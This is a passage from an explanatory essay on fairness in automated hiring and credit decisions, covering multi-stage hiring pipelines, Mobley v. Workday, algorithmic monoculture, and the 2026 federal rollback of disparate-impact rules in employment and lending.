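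Dwork and colleagues show that a hiring pipeline can go wrong in a similar way, even with only two steps and one task. In their main example, a company hires a team for a project and later promotes the team's best performer, so a person's chance of promotion depends on who else the company put on the team.

Suppose Carl is rated 0.9 for a job, Ana and Bea 0.5, and Dan 0.1. The distance between two candidates is the difference between their ratings, so Ana and Bea count as identical. The company flips a coin to decide which of two teams to hire, and a manager later promotes one of that team's two members, with better odds for the stronger one.

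| Team | Chance of being hired | Chances of promotion once hired |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Carl | 50% | Ana 30%, Carl 70% |
| Bea and Dan | 50% | Bea 70%, Dan 30% |

All four candidates have the same chance of being hired, so the hiring step is individually fair. Within each team, the ratings and the promotion chances both differ by 0.4, so the promotion step is fair to the people it compares. Yet Bea's chance of promotion is more than twice Ana's. The promotion step never compares them because they are never on the same team.

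A company could create this pattern deliberately by pairing minority candidates with stronger colleagues from the majority. It could also do so with good intentions, for instance by giving every minority employee an experienced mentor on the team.

The gap can be as large as possible. Suppose a company sorts candidates into fixed teams, hires one team at random, and later gives all its members a bonus if it is the one favored team, and none of them a bonus otherwise. Every candidate has an equal chance of being hired, and teammates always get the same bonus. But if two identical candidates are on different teams and only one is on the favored team, that candidate is certain to get a bonus if hired, while the other is certain not to. An auditor who checked hiring and bonuses separately would find no fault with either.

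Testing the whole pipeline as a single unit would expose many of these problems, but Dwork and colleagues argue that this is not enough. The company cannot tell from a bad overall result which step to redesign. The approach also locks the company into one combined procedure, although firms often need to change pay and promotion policies after hiring people.

An overall test can also miss a serious difference in treatment. Suppose two candidates are 0.1 apart and each has a 10 percent chance of being hired. If hired, one has a 90 percent chance of promotion and the other a 20 percent chance. When they apply, their chances of promotion are 9 percent and 2 percent, a gap of 0.07 that satisfies the condition. Once they have job offers, the gap is 0.7. Which gap matters depends partly on timing. The gap at the job offer seems more relevant if promotion comes a year after hiring, and the gap at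 application seems more relevant if an interview immediately follows a résumé screen.

Averages can hide differences in certainty too. One employee might have a 70 percent chance of promotion whichever team she joins. An equally qualified colleague might be certain of promotion on some teams and certain to miss it on others, with the same 70 percent chance overall.

Dwork and colleagues propose designing the hiring step to account for the kinds of rules that managers may later apply. The company then gives similar candidates similar chances of ending up in each kind of team. In the example, it could choose with equal probability among four teams: Ana with Carl, Ana with Dan, Bea with Carl and Bea with Dan. Once hired, Ana and Bea would each have a 50 percent chance of promotion.

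The people who hire need to know only which promotion rules are permitted, not which one each manager will choose. Managers can choose any permitted rule, but they may not change it because of who is on the team, for example by switching to equal bonuses because they dislike the person who would have earned the largest one. Someone senior to both groups therefore has to set the permitted rules and hold managers to them.

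### Which practice a plaintiff must challenge

American law usually requires a plaintiff to identify the part of a pipeline that caused the harm. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that workers at an Alaska salmon cannery had to show which specific hiring practice had produced a racial imbalance in the workforce, not just that the imbalance existed.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and kept this requirement. A plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even if the employer proves this, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparate impact.

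Under an exception in the act, the court may treat the whole process as one practice if the plaintiff proves that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. A single score that blends a résumé, a test and an interview might qualify if experts cannot work out how much each contributes.

This makes the employer's design choices legally important. In the three-step example, a group B applicant can easily separate the steps, so she has to challenge a single step with a ratio of 0.85. She could still argue that a gap of 12 percentage points among 2,000 applicants is significant, but a small employer's figures might not support that argument. If the employer in the example combined the same information into one inseparable score, she could challenge the overall ratio of 0.61.

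### The Justice Department's attack on disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so Title VII remained in force.

In February 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department whether the commission's approach to disparate impact was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel answered no in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated June 9. In *Teal*, by contrast, the EEOC had declined to join the Justice Department's brief supporting Connecticut.

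The office reasons that the Constitution and Title VII guarantee equal treatment but not equal outcomes, and that liability for outcomes pushes employers to treat people differently by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who would have been promoted, because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. The office argues that since government may not discriminate by race, it also may not pressure employers into doing so. It adds that this pressure is constant because nearly every hiring requirement has a disparate impact on some group.

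The office therefore proposed to save the statute by reading it narrowly rather than call it unconstitutional. Disparate impact would serve only to uncover practices that are probably intentional discrimination. Courts would presume that tests, background checks and similar requirements are job related, and an employer would need only a reasonable business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause less disparity.

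The office also objects to the Uniform Guidelines' requirements for proving that a test is valid. Depending on the type of study, the Guidelines list 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation, which the office considers far more than the law can demand.

On this reading, Winnie Teal would probably have lost. A court would have presumed that a written test was related to a supervisor's job, and she would have needed to find a test that worked equally well and excluded fewer Black candidates.

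The statute's text and history count heavily against this reading. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which established disparate-impact liability, the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though lower courts had found that it did not intend to discriminate. The office acknowledges this but responds that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Title VII already bans intentional discrimination in a separate provision, so the narrow reading makes the 1991 provision largely redundant. The act also lets a plaintiff win either because the employer cannot justify its practice or because it refuses a better alternative, but the office would require proof of an alternative in every case. Finally, the office takes its lenient test for employers largely from a 2015 Supreme Court decision on housing, which interpreted a different statute.

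The argument about quotas is stronger, but *Teal* weakens it. Connecticut could not escape liability by promoting more Black candidates at the end, so a racially balanced total gives an employer no protection. The 1991 act also forbids employers to adjust test scores by race. The safest response to a test with unequal results is to make sure it measures ability to do the job, or to replace it with one that does, and either way every candidate takes the same test.

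The office would object even to some of these changes, because it holds that an employer discriminates if it adopts a race-neutral procedure in order to alter the racial balance. Much of the dispute depends on this claim. A company that drops an irrelevant test after noticing that it excludes Black applicants has paid attention to race, but no white applicant has lost anything the company had good reason to give. The claim is more persuasive when the employer gives up a useful test, or discards results after people have studied for the exam and passed, as New Haven did.

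A rule based on likely intent has a further weakness in automated hiring. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows observes that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that not even the employer can explain. She argues that civil rights law applies the right test to any screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires. A court can investigate that without finding anyone who wanted a discriminatory result. The EEOC took a similar approach in *Title VII and AI* (2023), which explained how existing disparate-impact rules may apply to AI selection tools.

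### What the EEOC has done since

The EEOC has moved toward the Justice Department's opinion. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the commission voted on October 8, 2026, to withdraw its 2012 advice to employers on screening applicants with criminal histories. The Justice Department had criticized similar advice on background checks in June. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring had gone to the White House for review. That description fits the Uniform Guidelines.

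Courts do not have to follow the opinion, and workers can bring disparate-impact suits without the EEOC's support. The opinion also does not address age discrimination, which falls under a different statute and is among the claims in *Mobley v. Workday*, a private suit over automated screening. An employer that relied on the opinion and stopped checking its hiring tools could therefore still lose in court.

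But a worker needs figures to bring such a suit. In July 2026, the administration sought to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of private employers report the makeup of their workforces each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). The commission voted 2–1 on December 8 to end it, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

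Those reports showed who worked at a company, broken down by job category, but not who had failed a test or a résumé screen. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers are supposed to keep records of how their selection procedures affect each race, sex and ethnic group. If the commission withdraws the guidelines and nothing replaces them, some employers may stop keeping those records. It would then be harder for applicants like Teal to show that a particular step had shut them out, and for regulators to work out how several small gaps had combined.

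## Mobley v. Workday and one screening tool used by many employers

Connecticut controlled every step of the process in which Winnie Teal lost her promotion. Many employers now buy tools for the first step, screening applications, from an outside company that sells the same tools to other employers. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in San Francisco, is about one such company. Workday's software collects and sorts job applications, and the company says more than 11,500 organizations use it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

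Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. One job had much the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for the same company. Another employer rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

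In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. The plaintiffs, who now include three other named applicants, allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, so it favors applicants who resemble them. Mobley also alleges that some applications required personality tests on which people with depression or anxiety tend to do worse. Workday calls the claims false. It told HR Dive, a trade publication, that its tools assess only job qualifications and that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes".

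### The rulings from 2024 to 2026

Workday first argued that discrimination law did not cover it because it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in July 2024 (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*). The federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and she found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers let Workday's tools do a traditional part of their job, deciding whom to reject and whom to interview. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and reject everyone over forty, where the company that made the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision.

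At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they could not be liable for intentional discrimination, and under Workday's argument the vendor would not be liable either. Lin thought Congress had included agents to close this gap. She dismissed the claims that Workday meant to discriminate and that it was an employment agency, but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead.

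Mobley did not know who got any of the jobs. Lin still found his rejections suggestive because Workday was the "common denominator", and compared them to a hundred qualified applicants like him all being rejected by one employer.

That comparison was enough to start a lawsuit, but it is weak evidence of discrimination. Dayton's BIN 1340 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) that the plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. Real applicants differ in strength and in how ambitiously they apply, so long runs of rejections must be more common than that.

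In May 2025, Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a nationwide group. The group covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, whose applications its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened, and who did not get a recommendation. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares a résumé with a job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

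Workday objected that employers choose which features to switch on and that the effects would vary from one employer to another. Lin treated the AI recommendation system as a single policy that applied to everyone in the group, and held that whether it disadvantages older applicants can be answered for all of them at once. She compared the system to a national company's promotion policy, which can be challenged as a whole even if some regions show no disparity. The ruling was preliminary, and the standard of proof was low. It only allowed other applicants to be told about the case and join it.

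Lin issued two more rulings on the scope of the case in 2026. On March 6 she held that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive (2026) reports. She dismissed the California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, but allowed the plaintiffs to try again. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing describes the practical effect as "not much, carry on".

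On June 22 Lin let the revised California claims and the disability claim proceed. The California ruling matters more for deciding who is responsible. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Lin held that under California law a vendor is directly responsible for its own part in hiring, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. A vendor could therefore be liable even if no employer had broken the law. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page.

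### What remains unproven

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to run the case as a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

Workday mainly argues that there is no single tool. The plaintiffs challenge three features, and Workday says that two companies built them and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them for itself. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the case. It adds that the plaintiffs themselves report rejection or silence from both the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not.

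Comparing rejection rates at employers with and without the feature would provide important evidence. Individual accounts cannot show much, because most applications fail anyway. If employers without the feature rejected 93 percent of older applicants and employers with it rejected 97 percent, the feature would have cut their chances by more than half, but nearly everyone in both groups would still report a rejection.

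The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the data they would need. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its bias tests. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that the court also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, because that data belongs to the employers. Workday now points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, but it also says that the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include applicants' ages.

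### Why one employer's records are not enough

Even an employer that shared all its records might not be able to detect a problem. Suppose it has 40 applicants over forty and 40 younger ones, and the tool recommends 9 of the older applicants and 12 of the younger. That difference could easily be due to chance. If 500 employers get the same result, the tool has recommended 4,500 of 20,000 older applicants and 6,000 of 20,000 younger ones, a difference too large to be due to chance. Someone has to combine the employers' records to see this, and the tool's supplier is the obvious candidate.

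The case therefore moves measurement and liability beyond the single employer, but not the legal wrong. In her 2025 order, Lin described the injury as having to compete "on unequal footing", which can happen in a single application to one company. Mobley's claim also depends on race, age and disability. Someone rejected by every employer because of a meaningless quirk in their résumé's format would usually have no discrimination claim, however many jobs they lost.

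That person is in the same position as Jamila, whom one lender after another refused because of her name. Creel and Hellman's account of systemic exclusion covers both cases, since it holds that the wrong lies in being shut out everywhere for no good reason. They explain in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that a single rejection does not amount to this wrong because people do not generally have a right to a non-arbitrary decision from a private employer.

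A shared tool can make this kind of exclusion much more common. If ten employers each reject 30 percent of the same million applicants and decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.3 to the tenth power, so about 6 people would be rejected by all ten. If the employers all use one model and follow it, they all reject the same 300,000 people.

| Tools in use among the ten employers | People rejected by all ten, per million |
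|---|---|
| Ten independent tools | 6 |
| Five independent tools, two employers each | 2,430 |
| Two independent tools, five employers each | 90,000 |
| One shared tool | 300,000 |

In every row, applicants get three rejections on average. No employer rejects more people under the shared tool, so no employer's own statistics would change.

Only some of the 300,000 rejected applicants have a valid complaint. If 200,000 of them cannot do the work, ten employers who evaluated them carefully and separately would also all reject them. Creel and Hellman's argument applies to the other 100,000, whom the model rejects for no good reason. If the employers made the same number of mistakes independently, almost certainly none of the qualified applicants would be rejected by all ten.

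Ten hiring decisions that are each permissible may still add up to a wrong when the employers share a screening model. An applicant whom the model misjudges will be rejected for as long as employers keep using it. Someone rejected ten times for unrelated, arbitrary reasons is also left without a job, but still has an ordinary chance with the eleventh employer. When the model is shared, the repeated rejections also have a single cause that someone could remove, which makes it easier to say that somebody owes the applicant a remedy.

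### When a better tool makes everyone worse off

Greater accuracy does not guarantee that a shared tool is worth having, though employers might defend it on that ground. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan study what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, which they call *algorithmic monoculture*. They prove that each of two firms can be better off using a more accurate shared algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both can end up with worse hires than if neither had used it.

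A simplified example shows why. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Chance decides which firm picks first. A firm's own recruiter ranks the three correctly 80 percent of the time, and the shared tool does so 94 percent of the time. When either makes a mistake, it ranks the best candidate last.

| | Chance that nobody hires the best candidate | Average value of each firm's hire |
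|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 4% | 7.3 |
| One uses the tool, one its recruiter | 1.2% | 7.8 with the tool, 7.1 with the recruiter |
| Both use the tool | 6% | 7.2 |

Two recruiters miss the best candidate only if both make a mistake, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both firms use the same tool, a single mistake is enough. Yet a firm gets better hires when it switches from its recruiter to the tool, going from 7.3 to 7.8 if the other firm keeps its recruiter and from 7.1 to 7.2 if it does not. So both firms buy the tool and end up with slightly worse hires than if both had kept their recruiters, 7.2 instead of 7.3.

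The loss in this example is small, and it disappears if the tool is right more than 96 percent of the time. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg model a larger market with many firms and applicants. They find that a shared algorithm tends to select weaker applicants, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's result would suggest, but also matches more applicants to their first choice. This is because an applicant whom every firm ranks highly can choose among them. Monoculture is therefore not bad for applicants as a whole, though it can still hurt those whom the algorithm consistently ranks too low.

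### How much real systems overlap

Real employers fall somewhere between complete independence and a single model. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring where they fall by dividing the share of people who get a bad result from every system by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance, and higher ratios mean more *outcome homogenization*. In the example of ten employers, the shared tool has a ratio of about 50,000.

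In their experiments, models trained on the same data reliably had more homogeneous outcomes. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial or other groups, so a group audit could miss much of it. When they built models for different tasks on top of the same large pretrained model, the results were mixed and depended on how they adapted it.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial products across 11 datasets of text, images and speech, and found that some people got a wrong result from every available product. When one product improved, the gains went mostly to people whom another product already classified correctly. Some of these shared errors must come from cases that would be hard for any system, such as a blurred image, rather than from shared data or methods. Either way, switching to another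 product does not help the person affected.

Employers now also use language models to screen résumés, and using different models may not make their decisions much more varied. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. If that pattern holds as models improve, employers who each choose the best available model will get results closer to those they would get if they all used the same one.

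This evidence weakens part of Workday's defense as a moral argument, whatever its legal merits. Tools built by different companies and trained on different data can still reject many of the same people. But none of these studies measured Workday's products, and the court has yet to decide how much customers' settings change the results.

### Lotteries, varied tools and human review

The simplest remedy is for employers to use different tools. In the example, going from one tool to two reduces the number of people rejected everywhere from 300,000 to 90,000 if the tools are independent. If the second tool rejects 60 percent of the people the first one rejected, the number falls only to 180,000. Tools with different brand names can still reject many of the same people, so checking for variety requires comparing whom each tool rejects.

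Creel and Hellman suggest adding randomness. If each of the ten employers interviewed a random tenth of the applicants whom the shared tool rejects, an applicant the tool had misjudged would have about a 65 percent chance of at least one interview, and the number rejected everywhere would fall to about 105,000. Each employer would conduct three more interviews for every hundred applicants. The employers would have to hold separate lotteries, because a single draw by the vendor, sent to all of them, would only change which applicants were rejected everywhere.

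Employers can reduce the drawbacks of a lottery by limiting it to applicants near the cut-off, where the score is least useful for judging who is better. This also fits the individual fairness condition in *Fairness Through Awareness*, which compares people's chances. A strict cut-off rejects one applicant and guarantees an interview to a nearly identical one, while a lottery can give them similar odds. A lottery limited in this way would not help people whom the model wrongly ranks at the very bottom. Jain, Creel and Wilson argue more generally, in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), that distributing scarce opportunities fairly often requires some randomness.

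A lottery does little to reduce disparities between groups. If a tool passes 70 percent of younger applicants and 50 percent of older ones, randomly interviewing a tenth of those it rejects raises the rates to 73 and 55 percent. The ratio of the older group's rate to the younger group's rises only from 0.71 to 0.75. If Mobley's allegations are true, the remedy is a better tool.

A right to human review could correct mistakes instead of leaving them to chance, but only if reviewers judge the application afresh. A recruiter who sees "low" next to a name before opening the résumé may agree with that rating. An applicant screened by a hundred employers would also have to request a review from each one. If Workday is correct that recruiters already make every decision, a formal right to human review would add little.

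The objection to all these remedies, that no single employer controls the pattern, is only partly true. If one of the ten employers replaced the shared tool with an independent evaluation, the number of people rejected everywhere would fall from 300,000 to 90,000. But the 210,000 people it let through would still have only one employer open to them instead of ten, and the employer could not tell from its own files that it had helped anyone. Its hires might also be slightly worse, as they were for the firm that kept its recruiter in the example.

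A vendor is better placed to act, because it can vary its models, offer separate lotteries and test its tools across customers. Lin's rulings give it a legal reason to look for disparities between protected groups, though the privilege ruling means it may keep its findings confidential. But a vendor controls only its own products. A regulator could look for people whom competing products all reject by having every large vendor score the same set of test résumés and comparing the results. This would not require access to any employer's files.

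## Credit scoring and what is owed to applicants and groups

American lenders have to tell applicants why they were rejected, which employers like those that rejected Derek Mobley seldom have to do. For almost fifty years, federal credit rules also covered unintended harm to groups, until the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that protection in 2026. Neither duty covers what happens to borrowers after they get the money, which computer scientists have studied separately.

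### Reasons for a refusal

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant why, or tell her that she may ask. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to give the specific reasons that mattered most. It cannot just tell her that her score was too low or that she fell short of its internal standards. Under the official commentary, the lender must disclose a factor it used, such as the age of a car, even if she cannot see what that has to do with repayment. The 2026 changes to Regulation B did not alter these requirements, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

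For scoring systems, the commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people whose total score was at or just above the pass mark. The lender reports the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. Suppose the bank that refused Jamila uses a points system with a pass mark of 175.

| Factor | Jamila's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
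|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 62 | 59 | none |
| Length of credit history | 38 | 42 | 4 |
| Existing debts | 52 | 51 | none |
| First name | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 152 | 176 | 24 |

Jamila's first name lowered her credit score more than any other factor, so the bank has to list it in her refusal letter. Having to do so will probably make the bank notice its mistake before Jamila does, and correcting it would help every later applicant with that name.

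A lender can identify the reasons for a denial from a points-based credit score because the points add up. In a more complex model, an applicant's name might matter only if she has a short credit history. There is then no single correct way to divide responsibility for the denial between the two, and different techniques can give the same applicant different reasons. A denial letter can also be accurate and leave a bad rule in place. A lender that uses the average default rate at an applicant's college can truthfully give that as its reason, but it is still judging her by her classmates' record.

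### When a score counts as a decision

EU data protection law gives people a general right not to face significant decisions that a machine makes alone. The law allows exceptions, for example when a contract requires such a decision, but the person can then usually ask for human review, give their side and contest the result.

In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU Court of Justice considered who owes these protections when one company scores people and another lends to them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had sent a poor score to a lender, which refused the applicant a loan. When the applicant asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and its general method but withheld the weights, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the duty to explain would fall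 only on the lender, which did not have the information. Judge Lin later saw a similar gap in responsibility between Workday and the employers that use its software.

The ruling places a duty on the company that produces an output, but only because of how another company uses it. SCHUFA could calculate two identical scores and have different duties for each, because one lender follows scores almost automatically and another treats them as one factor among many. The court set no percentage for how closely a lender must follow the score before the duty applies, and an agency may not know how its clients make decisions.

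In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had relied on an automated credit assessment to refuse a customer a contract costing ten euros a month. The court held that the customer could demand an understandable explanation of how the credit assessment company had actually used the customer's data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A credit assessment company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

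Jamila could learn from an explanation of this sort that an ordinary first name would have given her 176 points and the loan. The American letter would list her name and credit history without showing that her name alone led to the refusal. But she could not learn from either one whether the lender refuses women, or Black applicants, more often than others.

### The effects test and why the Bureau removed it

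The effects test, credit law's version of disparate impact, addressed that question. The Federal Reserve Board, which was in charge of Regulation B in the 1970s, introduced the test. Under it, a lender could defend a practice that fell harder on one group by showing that the practice met a legitimate business need, and that the lender could not reasonably meet that need as well with a less unequal practice.

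The CFPB's rule removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026. The CFPB's main argument, in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), is based on the statute's wording. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, but it has no phrase about results. The employment and housing statutes do, and the Supreme Court relied heavily on the Fair Housing Act's "otherwise make unavailable" when it allowed disparate-impact claims in housing in 2015. For ECOA, the Federal Reserve had relied on congressional committee reports instead, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the statute allows disparate-impact claims.

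The Bureau also worries that lenders who fear liability will weigh race when they set their policies. It thinks this raises constitutional problems much like those the Justice Department sees in employment law. It adds that lenders may avoid new methods, including AI models, that could expand access to credit. Lenders are still prohibited from deliberately using a neutral factor as a stand-in for race.

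The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The critics' best legal argument is that, in the same 2015 housing case, the Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under a second provision, which covers mortgage lending and has no phrase about results. The Bureau replies that the Court hardly explained this, and that the provision sits beside an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if only intent mattered. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but it means that mortgage lenders, which both statutes cover, would face different standards under two very similar bans on discrimination.

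Critics also note that a Senate committee wrote in 1976 that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and that Congress rejected two bills in the 1990s that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA, although the Supreme Court vacated one of those rulings on other grounds. Two more have assumed without deciding that such claims are allowed. The Bureau answers that none of these courts analyzed the statute's text closely.

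There is little evidence about the practical effects. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that the Bureau expects lower compliance costs but has no data to quantify the savings. Opponents complained that the Bureau had given no examples of lenders balancing their loans by race to avoid liability. They also argued that intent is hard to prove when a model makes the decision. For example, the developers of a model that uses college default rates may never have thought about race. A court that considers only their intentions will then find nothing wrong, however large the racial gap in outcomes is.

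The same rule narrowed a ban on discouraging people from applying. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that a lender's choice of where to open branches or advertise no longer counts as discouragement by itself. Someone who never hears about a loan gets no refusal letter and doesn't appear in the lender's approval figures. NCLC, which opposes the rule, predicts that lenders will steer online advertisements for their best loans away from some groups.

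### Lawsuits and state law

The National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two companies sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026 to challenge the revised ECOA rule. One company does statistical analysis for lenders and the other develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments are due to continue until January 12, 2027. In a later post, Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and that the conservative majority may well agree with the Bureau.

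The plaintiffs must also show that the rule harms them, which Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, describes as the usual obstacle for organizations that sue. The harm the Alliance claims is that lenders will stop working with it on reducing disparate impact. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed their suit in October, and it is before a different federal court, in Massachusetts. Rouzer announced that suit for NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs.

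Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other home loans under the Fair Housing Act. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, their protection depends on the state. NCLC counts California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws.

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general that it had failed to test its automated underwriting for disparate impact. One input was the average default rate at each applicant's college, which allegedly led to worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white ones. The settlement also required Earnest to set up a system for overseeing its models, with regular fair-lending tests. No court ruled on the allegations, and the settlement came before the federal change, so it is not a precedent for what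 state law requires now. But it shows that a state can require testing without waiting for a refused applicant to work out what went wrong.

Lenders are contesting this approach too. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids.

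### Looking for a less discriminatory model

The last part of the effects test is whether a less unequal method would work as well. This matters more for models than it did for loan officers, because several models often predict about equally well. A lender can look for a less unequal one by removing inputs, changing how it trains the model, or penalizing gaps between groups during training. Suppose a lender tests three versions on 10,000 past loans.

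| Model | Correct predictions | Approved, group 1 | Approved, group 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 90.0% | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| Without college default rates | 89.9% | 59% | 50% | 0.85 |
| With a strong penalty for gaps | 87.0% | 56% | 54% | 0.96 |

The difference in accuracy between the top two versions could easily be chance, so the lender has no good reason to keep the current model. Lazar and Stone's principle would require the switch if group 2 is disadvantaged, regardless of the law. The third version is harder to judge because its loss of accuracy is probably real, and whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much harm the extra mistakes do and who bears it.

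Disputes over credit models are often about whether a fairer alternative performs well enough. Relman Colfax, a law firm, monitored the online lender Upstart under an agreement with civil rights and borrower groups, and identified an alternative model with smaller racial gaps. When the monitoring ended in 2024, the firm and Upstart still disagreed about whether its performance was adequate.

The search for a fairer model has other limits. Nobody can test every possible model, so a lender can never prove that no better one exists. If it tries thousands, some will look fairer on old data by luck but be no fairer to new applicants. The data may also leave out people the lender refused. Where groups really differ in how often they repay, no search will remove the whole gap without losing some accuracy or changing the cut-off.

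A lender also needs to know who belongs to which group. Outside mortgage lending, American lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so they estimate it from names and addresses. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep doing this to check their own decisions, but the agency declined to address the point in the rule.

Switching models also means refusing some people whom the old one would have approved. In the example, the approval rate in group 1 falls by one percentage point. Someone who loses a loan this way has a weak complaint, because the two models predict equally well and nobody was entitled to be scored by the first. The complaint would be stronger under the third version, if the lender refused good borrowers to bring the rates together.

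### What a loan does to the borrower

A higher approval rate helps a group only if the loans do. The model that Fazelpour and colleagues drew on, from Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, gives a way to check. Let ρ be the chance that a borrower repays. If repaying adds 75 points to a credit score and defaulting takes away 150, the average change is:

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

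This is positive only when ρ is above two thirds. If the lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, its average profit is:

ρ − 4(1 − ρ) = 5ρ − 4

So it makes money only when ρ is above 80 percent.

| Chance of repayment | Average change in credit score | Lender's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 80% | +30 | 0 |
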